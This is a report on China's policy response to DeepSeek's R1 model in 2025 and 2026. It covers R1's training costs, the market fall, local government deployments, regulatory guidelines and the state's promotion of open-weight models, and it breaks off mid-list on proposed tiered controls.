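# China's policy response to the DeepSeek moment of early 2025

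## China's AI policy before 2025 and the release of DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. R1 came close to the best American systems on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. A week later the shares of American chip companies fell sharply. China's leaders took the model as a sign that the country had largely closed its gap with the United States in AI. This shock to markets and politics became known as the DeepSeek moment.

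China's central and local governments responded to R1 by courting DeepSeek, using its models in public offices, and promoting the open release of AI models. Many of these policies had begun before R1, so understanding what it changed requires knowing China's earlier AI policy.

### Four steps in AI policy, 2017 to 2024

In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describe the next three years as ones of heavy investment and very little regulation. Provinces and cities competed for AI companies by offering research parks and subsidies. The plan directed an existing system of government venture capital funds, which dated back to 2005, toward AI and created few new ways of raising money. Chinese startups' share of global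 equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Officials at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of separate applications, such as face recognition and industrial automation.

From 2020 the Communist Party tightened its control over technology companies. Regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and required companies to file their algorithms in a new registry. Leaders believed China's economy and AI industry were strong enough to withstand these measures. GDP grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for face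 recognition.

Two shocks in late 2022 ended that confidence. In October the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training AI models and of the equipment for making them. These export controls threatened China's supply of compute, the chips and computing time that large models depend on. In November the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China, five years after the national plan. The Carnegie researchers judge that the controls did modest damage at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chip designer Nvidia developed new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody in Beijing could have known this in 2022. The economy was also weak. Growth fell to 3.1 percent that year, and youth unemployment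 reached 21.3 percent in June 2023.

In the fourth step, before R1 appeared, the government loosened its AI rules and pushed for adoption. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard that no developer could meet. Scholars published objections, and the search company Baidu lobbied quietly. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 adopted many of the scholars' suggestions but remained burdensome. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second signatory, which reflected its growing influence relative to the internet regulator. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law. In 2024 the regulator registered 238 generative AI services, up from 64 in 2023, and the leadership announced the AI+ initiative, a campaign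 to spread AI through industry and public services.

The Carnegie researchers see a cycle in which the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The pattern fits these events but rests on very few policy shifts. The researchers also point out that technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, which makes it hard to tell which one drove policy before then. After R1, confidence returned but the economy stayed weak.

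### DeepSeek and the question of state support

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an AI-driven stock-trading hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. High-Flyer built its first computing cluster in 2019 and reportedly acquired 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the export controls began. In July 2023, the same month as the softened rules, it spun off DeepSeek as a separate company under Liang and continued to fund it. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to a translation quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

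Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support". They also conclude that major political recognition came only after its V3 model of December 2024 had attracted wide attention, when Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a symposium. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, likewise find no evidence that the party-state played a part in the breakthrough. The Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?* contrasts DeepSeek with the telecoms company Huawei and the carmaker BYD, which both received extensive direct benefits.

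Other sources put DeepSeek closer to the state. A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cites a Radio Free Asia investigation that found close ties to the Communist Party. The commentary adds that a 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced High-Flyer to turn to AI research, and that by December 2023 DeepSeek held the official status of a national high-tech enterprise. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* also lists government recognition and closeness to leading research institutions among the early signs of the company's promise, but calls the effect of official backing debatable. These points carry limited weight, because the official status shows that officials had noticed the firm, not that they paid for its models. High-Flyer also began buying AI hardware two years before the crackdown that supposedly forced it into AI research.

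Indirect help is much better documented. Meinhardt and colleagues name three forms: decades of education policy that produced many engineers, public funding of AI research, and state-built computing infrastructure. The engineers probably mattered most to DeepSeek. The Diplomat's *Should Beijing Get Credit for Incubating DeepSeek?* (2025) reports that its core staff all graduated from leading Chinese universities. Liang studied in Hangzhou, where local government also offered startups cheap land, rent subsidies and tax breaks. State-built computing centres probably mattered least, because DeepSeek trained its models on its own cluster.

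This was in line with general policy. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* describes how AI model developers benefited from a favorable environment but received less direct support than chipmakers. Ties with the state have since become closer. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* reports that a national AI fund later planned to invest in DeepSeek.

### What R1 was and what its licence allowed

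DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3 Base, a general language model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one piece of text. This design, known as a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of computation. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the further training. DeepSeek first gave the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, a simple program scored them for correctness and format, and the training made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

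That first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the team trained R1 in several stages, adding examples of readable reasoning and ordinary writing. The longer version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024 against 79.2 for o1, and the two were nearly level in competitive programming. OpenAI's model scored higher on graduate-level science questions, 75.7 to 71.5, and much higher on short factual questions, 47.0 to 30.1. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports, because researchers in mainland China had trouble getting access to o1.

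A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its output. With a closed model such as o1, users send their questions to the developer's servers through an app or a paid connection (API). With an open-weight model, users can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, keep their data there, and train the model further. The developer has no practical way to switch it off. Running a model of R1's size takes considerable hardware, so DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's outputs. R1 was not fully open source, because DeepSeek kept its training data private.

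The licence determines what users may lawfully do with a model's weights, and R1's licence differed from V3's. DeepSeek had released V3's weights under its own licence. That licence permits commercial use but bars any military use, according to Legaltech News' *Open Source Licensing* (2025), which mistakenly attributes it to R1. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License* also lists a ban on fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. The licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB requires anyone who passes on a modified version to impose at least the same restrictions on the next user. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret the terms more strictly, as limiting redistribution and large-scale commercial use.

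DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a short, standard software license that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the material if they keep the copyright notice. The license has no list of forbidden uses, so a company or a city government could build on R1 without asking DeepSeek for permission.

### What the training cost

DeepSeek published two cost figures nine months apart, and commentators often confuse them. The first, about $5.6 million, is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers the final training run of V3. The second, $294,000, covers the additional training that turned V3 Base into R1 and drew wide notice when the paper by Guo and colleagues appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a slower version of the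 H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
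| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Since R1 could not exist without V3, a fair figure for its computing cost includes both models, about $5.9 million in total. Even Kotasthane and colleagues compare the $294,000, which covers only the last stage of R1's training, with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies reportedly spent on entire models.

The reported number of chip-hours is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a token is a word or part of a word). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, well within an H800's rated speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and reaches a similar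 figure of about 2.5 million hours. These estimates show that the run could have taken the time DeepSeek reported, but not what else the company spent.

DeepSeek certainly spent much more than the figures it reported for V3 and R1. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which engineers tested designs and data. The R1 figure omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which the team ran on A100 chips. Neither figure includes salaries, and both count an assumed rent for the chips rather than their purchase price. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the price of 10,000 A100s alone at close to $80 million. Its estimate for DeepSeek's H800s, $50 million for 50,000 of them, must be too low, because at $1,000 each, three weeks of rent at DeepSeek's assumed rate would cover the purchase price. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training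 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is right, OpenAI bore some of the cost of DeepSeek's models.

Chip-hours are a better way to compare V3's training cost with its rivals' than setting $5.6 million against an American company's total spending on data centres, as many did in January 2025. Meta used 30.84 million hours on the faster H100 to train Llama 3.1-405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates as comparable to V3 or worse. DeepSeek needed about one eleventh of that chip time, a large saving but far smaller than the headlines suggested.

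### The market fall of 27 January 2025

DeepSeek published V3's cost in December and released R1 on 20 January, but most of the fall in share prices came on Monday 27 January. By then, DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent that day, the largest one-day loss of market value by any company in US stock market history. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that technology stocks lost roughly $1 trillion.

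*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), an analysis by an economist at the Bank of Italy, reports that an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1 percent, while the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, fell only 1.5 percent. Meta, a large buyer of chips, gained 1.9 percent. Taboga infers that investors were reacting more to R1's apparent low cost than to its abilities. If companies could train and run such a model for a fraction of the expected cost, they would need fewer chips. R1's prices also suggested low costs, since DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

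A later episode gives this reading some support. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also close to the best American models but cost users nearly as much. The S&P 500 again fell by 1.5 percent, but Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent, and rival Chinese developers lost the most in Taboga's comparison, with Zhipu AI down 35.1 percent. These are only two episodes, and Taboga warns that earnings reports and other news affected prices both times, so the falls do not measure the effect of either model.

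The investors of January 2025 were wrong on the main point, at least over the following eighteen months. Use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply, use of closed models grew too, and demand for AI chips did not decline. Taboga attributes this to cheaper models, which led people to use more AI.

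## Xi Jinping's symposium and the adoption of DeepSeek by local governments

DeepSeek released R1 at about noon on 20 January 2025, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. That afternoon the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang at a symposium in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Li had called it to hear opinions on the draft Government Work Report, the government's annual statement of its results and plans. Liang was one of nine speakers and the only one from a company that builds language models. The others included bankers, a university party secretary, the deputy director of a hospital and a champion gymnast.

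Policymakers at the highest level had noticed DeepSeek by the time of the meeting, as ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* concludes. The article introduces the meeting with R1's success, but R1 cannot have been the reason they noticed, because officials choose their guests before the day of a meeting and R1 had been public for only a few hours. American chip shares did not fall until a week later. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is a much more likely explanation.

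The invitation was more an honour than a promise of support. The state news agency Xinhua's account, *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), mentions neither Liang nor AI. Still, AI companies are rarely invited. When the premier held a similar meeting a year later, the head of the AI company MiniMax was only the second guest from the industry, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

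### Xi's symposium of 17 February 2025

Four weeks later, when R1 was famous, Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, presided, and Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang attended. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) lists six entrepreneurs who spoke:

- Ren Zhengfei of the telecoms company Huawei
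- Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of the agricultural company New Hope
- Yu Renrong of the chip company Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of the electronics company Xiaomi

Liang did not speak, but Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* places him in the front row, along with Jack Ma of Alibaba and Pony Ma of Tencent.

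The Japanese research institute RIETI counts 31 entrepreneurs at the meeting, none of them property developers. Five of the six speakers came from "hard tech" fields such as chips, robots and electric cars. RIETI reads Liang's presence as a sign that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy. But neither Xinhua's short English account of Xi's speech nor the longer official release, which Geopolitechs translated, mentions AI or DeepSeek. Xi spoke about private business in general, so the evidence that the meeting sent a message about DeepSeek is the guest list, not the speech.

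Xi promised private companies fair competition, equal access to capital and other resources, and entry to more infrastructure projects. He said officials would make loans easier to get, deal with unpaid bills and curb arbitrary fees, fines and inspections. He called the sector's troubles "local rather than systemic, temporary rather than permanent". He also asked entrepreneurs to be patriotic and warned that no company, public or private, could escape responsibility for breaking the law.

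Much of this repeated a symposium Xi held in November 2018, when many entrepreneurs feared that the state was pushing them out of the economy. Ten of them spoke, and Xi told them that "private entrepreneurs are our own people". He announced six groups of measures, beginning with tax cuts that the government carried out in 2019. Both meetings covered finance, late payments, fair competition and the protection of entrepreneurs' rights, which suggests that the earlier promises had not solved these problems. The official accounts of the 2025 meeting mention no comparable tax package. The larger difference was the choice of speakers. In RIETI's view, the leadership also wanted this choice to show that private companies were driving technological innovation.

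The main law to follow was the Private Economy Promotion Law, China's first basic law on the private sector. On the afternoon of the symposium, the national legislature's leaders proposed reviewing the draft a week later. The legislature passed it on 30 April, and it took effect on 20 May. Legislators had begun discussing the draft in December 2024, before R1's release, so the law was not a response to R1.

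The government had eased its pressure on technology companies well before the symposium in February 2025. It had softened its rules for generative AI in 2023 and was drafting the private economy law in 2024. Xi's handshake with entrepreneurs made this change of policy more visible, and many observers thought the symposium marked the end of the crackdown that began in 2020. Their best evidence was the attendance of Jack Ma, who had largely withdrawn from public life after regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, an Alibaba spin-off. But such a meeting does not guarantee much about future policy. Xi had spoken warmly of business at a similar one in July 2020, less than four months before regulators halted Ant's offering.

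### Supervision of DeepSeek and its staff

As DeepSeek's standing rose, the company and the authorities began to guard it more closely. Public knowledge of this comes almost entirely from press reports with anonymous sources. The main one is The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, from March 2025. Three people familiar with the company said that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two others said that the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company High-Flyer is based, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

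According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, employees who worked on AI models had to hand over their passports. NDTV, citing The Information, reported that High-Flyer held the passports. It remained unclear whether the order came from management or from the state. There is even less evidence for limits on recruiters. The website Noqta reports, without naming a source, that Zhejiang told headhunters to stop approaching DeepSeek's staff.

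Some travel controls were older than R1, though R1 probably made DeepSeek a more important company to protect. RNZ (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials were discouraging executives in AI and robotics from visiting the United States and its allies. Those who went had to report their plans in advance and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. Liang declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the founder of another AI startup had already cancelled an American trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions.

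The controls later spread and became stricter. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by ThePrint, reported in May 2026 that some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. Some had previously only had to report their trips. Chinese authorities have long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but rarely by the staff of private firms. This report also relied on unnamed people, and neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to Bloomberg. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that in April 2026 government agencies told several AI developers to refuse American capital unless they had clearance.

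The state has also acquired a non-controlling stake in DeepSeek. The company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in June 2026, when it first took money from outside investors. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that people had expected the state's chip investment fund to lead the round. Instead, Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, more than any other investor, which kept him in charge. The state's national AI fund was among the other backers, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026).

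### How a local government installs R1

Local governments could use DeepSeek's R1 without owning a stake in the company. Because the model was open-weight, they could run it themselves and keep official data on their own machines.

To install R1, technicians load the weights onto a government cloud or an internal network that connects public offices. They then link the model to the office's own documents, because R1's training data may not include a city's current rules. A common method is retrieval, in which software searches local files for passages relevant to a question and passes them to the model along with the question. Developers then build programs that connect the model to, for example, a form, a telephone hotline or a template for official letters.

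Most of the benefit comes from that last step, according to Wang Lei, whose company Beijing Wenge builds such programs and so has an interest in selling them. Wang told Ma (2025), in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help*, that installing DeepSeek alone was like having Windows without Word or WeChat. Although the model's weights are free, Ma puts the cost of deployment in the millions of yuan, mainly for computing power, which is a lot for a poor county.

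Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, was among the earliest adopters. In early February 2025, its Longgang district put R1 on its internal government network. Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) reports that the system served more than 20,000 civil servants and that Longgang added an assistant for businesses inside the messaging app WeChat. On 10 February, the city put the full version of R1 on its own government cloud. EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) describes tests of its functions, security and behaviour under peak loads. On 16 February, the city opened the service to all its agencies.

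Two days later Futian, another district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" for 240 tasks, including handling official documents, emergency management and attracting investment. These are software assistants that draw on DeepSeek and local files. Gao Zeng, a district official, told Ma that AI could not make independent decisions and might give biased results. Futian therefore gave each assistant a "human guardian", an official who is responsible for its mistakes.

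Other cities started with different work. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) describes a service that Beijing's city government launched on 4 March to advise businesses around the clock on registration and forms. Guiyang, the capital of the poorer southwestern province of Guizhou, used DeepSeek for a chatbot, for its 12345 line for complaints and questions, and for dispatching emergency services. A Guiyang official said the dispatch system could save lives by recommending first aid. Dispatching is also the riskiest of these uses, because a dispatcher may have only seconds to spot bad medical advice, while a clerk in Futian can correct a bad draft before it leaves the office.

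The most widely cited count comes from Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank. According to Thome, Zhiding found that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March 2025, about six weeks after R1's release. That was roughly a fifth of mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments and the more than 330 at the level below, combined. The count measures installation, not how many officials used the model or how well it worked, so a city with one chatbot could count as much as one that had opened R1 to every agency.

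### Whether Beijing ordered the adoption

The 2025 Government Work Report did not order this rapid adoption of DeepSeek. Li Qiang presented the report on 5 March at the Two Sessions, the annual March meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body. In the bilingual version from the State Council, China's cabinet, the passage on AI says the government will continue the AI+ initiative and support "the extensive application of large-scale AI models". The passage comes under the heading of the digital economy and goes on to cars, phones, robots and factory equipment. It names no company and sets local governments no target for using AI in their own offices. Thome goes further than the report, writing that the leadership signalled at the Two Sessions that it wanted DeepSeek deployed across the country.

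The timing is consistent with this. Longgang, Shenzhen and Futian had all installed R1 in February, and even Beijing's service began a day before Li's speech. Thome herself notes that the central government had not announced whether it would adopt DeepSeek.

The central government did encourage adoption in other ways. The AI+ initiative dates from the 2024 Government Work Report, and China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* describes local governments as already working on their own projects under it. The science ministry's national supercomputing platform offered DeepSeek's models by early February 2025. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reports that Longgang had launched 34 government AI applications since 2024, all on Chinese models. R1 therefore gave Longgang a stronger, freely available model for an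 existing programme. The model's release explains why so many governments chose DeepSeek and moved within weeks, but it does not explain their interest in using AI.

Local officials also had their own reasons to hurry. Official media credited early adopters, presenting Longgang as the first government body in Shenzhen to deploy R1, and Shenzhen as the first city in its province to do so and later as the first in the country to announce it. On 21 February Xinhua praised the city's use of AI, including the DeepSeek systems in Longgang and Futian. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen, a rising pioneer in AI* (2025) relays Xinhua's conclusion that Shenzhen's experience held valuable lessons for other cities. Such coverage would have given ambitious officials elsewhere a reason to adopt DeepSeek without being ordered to. This is an inference from how the press treated Shenzhen, but central regulators later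 complained about the behaviour that such incentives would produce.

### Doubts about the results and the guidelines of October 2025

The governments that ran the systems reported large gains. Futian said its assistants had cut the time for reviewing documents by 90 percent and raised accuracy in handling public requests from 70 to 95 percent. Liaoning province said DeepSeek identified the right department for a hotline complaint more than 95 percent of the time, against about 85 percent when staff did it by hand. These figures are hard to assess without knowing which cases the officials tested or who judged the answers. Futian also reported 95 percent accuracy for documents, but this refers to their format, so a correctly formatted document could still contain false statements.

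Language models sometimes produce convincing but invented answers, known as hallucinations. Ma lists these among the main problems for government use, along with the security of sensitive data. Wu Shenkuo of the Internet Society of China warned in Shenzhen Daily against over-reliance on AI and called for careful assessment of whether AI-assisted decisions were fair. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Thome cites, advised governments to check first whether they needed the service and could afford it. By late March 2025, Thome had found no widespread reports of failures in public services, but most of the systems were only weeks old.

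There were also doubts about the computing infrastructure. China announced more than 500 new data centres in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. Some of the investors had little to do with technology, including a maker of the flavouring MSG and a textile company. Many of the centres stood unused, yet Thome also describes a shortage of computing infrastructure as an obstacle to adoption in much of the country. Both can be true if the idle centres are in the wrong places or have unsuitable equipment. The idle centres show that a rush of local investment can produce unused capacity, which was also a risk for government AI systems.

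Central regulators addressed that risk in October 2025, two months after a broader AI+ policy document. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) jointly with the economic planning agency. The guidelines endorse most of what local governments were already doing. Their 13 recommended uses include answering questions from the public, drafting documents, sorting requests and responding to emergencies. They do not recommend DeepSeek or any other particular model.

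The agencies were much less happy with how local governments had adopted AI. They warned against "digital formalism", meaning digital projects that exist for show, which included blindly chasing technological leadership, building duplicate systems, and forcing staff to use tools that do not help. Regulators seldom list problems they have not seen, so this is fairly good evidence that some officials had adopted AI to impress their superiors.

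Under the guidelines, AI should only assist officials, and departments should label its output and warn users about its limits. In services to the public, they should guard against hallucinations, for example through human review or by comparing answers from several models. They must also prevent leaks of state secrets and other sensitive information. Futian's use of human guardians was already consistent with this approach.

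The biggest change was in who should run the models. Provinces may provide computing power and models for the governments below them, and cities should follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the systems of the government above them instead of building their own. The agencies describe the document as a basic reference, and it is too early to tell how strictly local governments will follow it. But it conflicts with how adoption began in Shenzhen, where Longgang, a district with the rank of a county, installed R1 on its own network days before the city had a system to share.

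## Open-weight models as Chinese state policy, 2025 to 2026

Longgang could install R1 on its own network because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. DeepSeek made that decision itself, and other Chinese companies also published their models' weights, mainly for commercial reasons. The government had favoured "open source" in its plans since 2017, and after R1 it made open-weight models part of its industrial policy and diplomacy. In 2026, as the models grew more capable, officials began to consider limits on releasing the strongest ones.

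### Why companies released their weights

Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models before R1. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese labs built their first models on Meta's open-weight Llama, and Alibaba was developing its Qwen family long before DeepSeek became famous. But some early licences were restrictive. Meinhardt and colleagues note that in 2024 Alibaba limited two versions of Qwen 2.5, including the largest, to research. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under a licence that, like R1's, allows broad commercial use.

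R1 changed the strategy of Zhipu, a Chinese AI startup also known as Z.ai, whose flagship model was closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, who said R1 had shown its leaders that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from its API. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li said. Li also thought a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". Open weights remove part of that objection, since a customer can run the model without sending any data to China.

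Baidu's release of the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 was more surprising, because its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the release to competitive pressure on developers to match the good models already available free under permissive licences.

Two further reasons for open release matter most to startups. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the attention DeepSeek received showed other startups how open release could help them attract investors and skilled staff. Open release also saves compute, because other companies can run the model on their chips, while the developer of a closed model has to serve every user on chips it owns or rents. This leaves a Chinese startup with few advanced chips more of them for training its next model.

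Open release is less clearly profitable. Alibaba hopes that people who build on Qwen will also buy its cloud services. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud business, so they depend more on paid access to their models and on helping clients install them.

These doubts help explain why some companies held back. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has released some open models but keeps its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max but has not published the model's weights. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. Two of the country's largest technology companies have thus kept important models closed, which would have been very unlikely if the state had ordered companies to publish their weights.

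### What the government endorsed

The Chinese government supported open source before today's language models existed. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the national AI plan of 2017, where it referred to sharing software and technical advances in general. Officials later applied the phrase to model weights. The foreign ministry also promoted open-source AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, more than a year before R1 was released.

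Three statements after R1 carried this further:

- **The Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025.** Like the 2023 initiative, it promoted open-source AI and shared development across borders. Meinhardt and colleagues sum up the message of the two documents in the phrase "equal rights to develop and use AI", which the government contrasts with American export controls and closed models.
- **The State Council's AI+ document, August 2025.** It called for "helping Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities", in Cheung and Wang's translation. It also encouraged academic institutions to count open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess researchers.
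- **Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, 17 July 2026.** At the World AI Conference, Xi said that "we must" also "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

This language encourages companies to release models openly but does not require them to publish their weights. Practical help remained mostly indirect, although Meinhardt and colleagues note that some local governments had begun to offer money and other support for open-source projects.

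In Webster's view, the Chinese government insists on both development and security in AI and has not yet decided how to balance them. He disagrees with some observers who concluded from Xi's speech that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks. The second of the four views on AI that Xi presented was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control.

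Webster's reading of the speech is the better one, but the government's conduct at the time favoured openness. Ten days later, Moonshot AI published the full weights of its powerful Kimi K3. Webster himself accepts that Beijing could have stopped such releases and infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

### Why open weights suited the state

One reason for China to support open-weight models is control over sensitive systems. If a Chinese ministry or bank depends on a foreign closed model, its data leaves the country, Chinese officials cannot inspect the model, and the owner can cut off the service. A domestic closed model solves the first two problems but leaves the user dependent on its developer. Government, financial and military users who have the weights can run a model offline and train it further on classified data. In May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University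 described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

This reason explains why the state wants Chinese institutions to hold the weights, but not why everyone else should have them too, since a developer could give its weights privately to a ministry. The other two reasons better explain public release.

Publishing model weights can increase demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. When a company publishes a model's weights, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to run it well. Customers who want to use a popular model then have another reason to consider a Chinese chip. Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's software advantage, although he said production capacity still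 held them back. Publishing weights also lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of compute.

The other is influence in developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai to help poorer countries get access to AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China founded a decade earlier, with models in place of loans. A loan takes years to arrange, whereas anyone with suitable computers can use a published model at once. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it", which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

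Zhang is a scholar, not an official, and this effect is so far only a hope. A permissive licence lets users retrain a Chinese model and run it on American hardware, so they need not adopt Chinese rules. Dependence is more likely where Chinese companies also supply the computing power. Huawei, for example, has offered DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries.

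### How widely the models spread

The best available figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of its downloads and American developers for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63 percent of the new models that users adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. Cheung and Wang put the number of models derived from Qwen at more than 100,000.

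These download figures show that developers took up Chinese models quickly, but they are a poor measure of everyday use, because one person may download a model many times and a single download can serve millions of people. No one can count how often people use a model on private machines. R1 was probably only part of the cause, since much of the growth came from Qwen, which Alibaba had been releasing for years.

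### The first moves towards limits

Once people have copied and modified published weights, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall them or see where they went. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that the government would soon change its policy, but thought a serious accident or a security threat could lead it to act quickly.

Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that by summer 2026 analysts thought regulation might come soon, as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 approached the best in the world. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

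Legal scholars had been working on a more systematic answer, which Cheung and Wang call tiered governance. In May 2026 a court under China's Supreme People's Court held a discussion on the subject, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

1. Developers would register basic and general-purpose open-source technology with regulators.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
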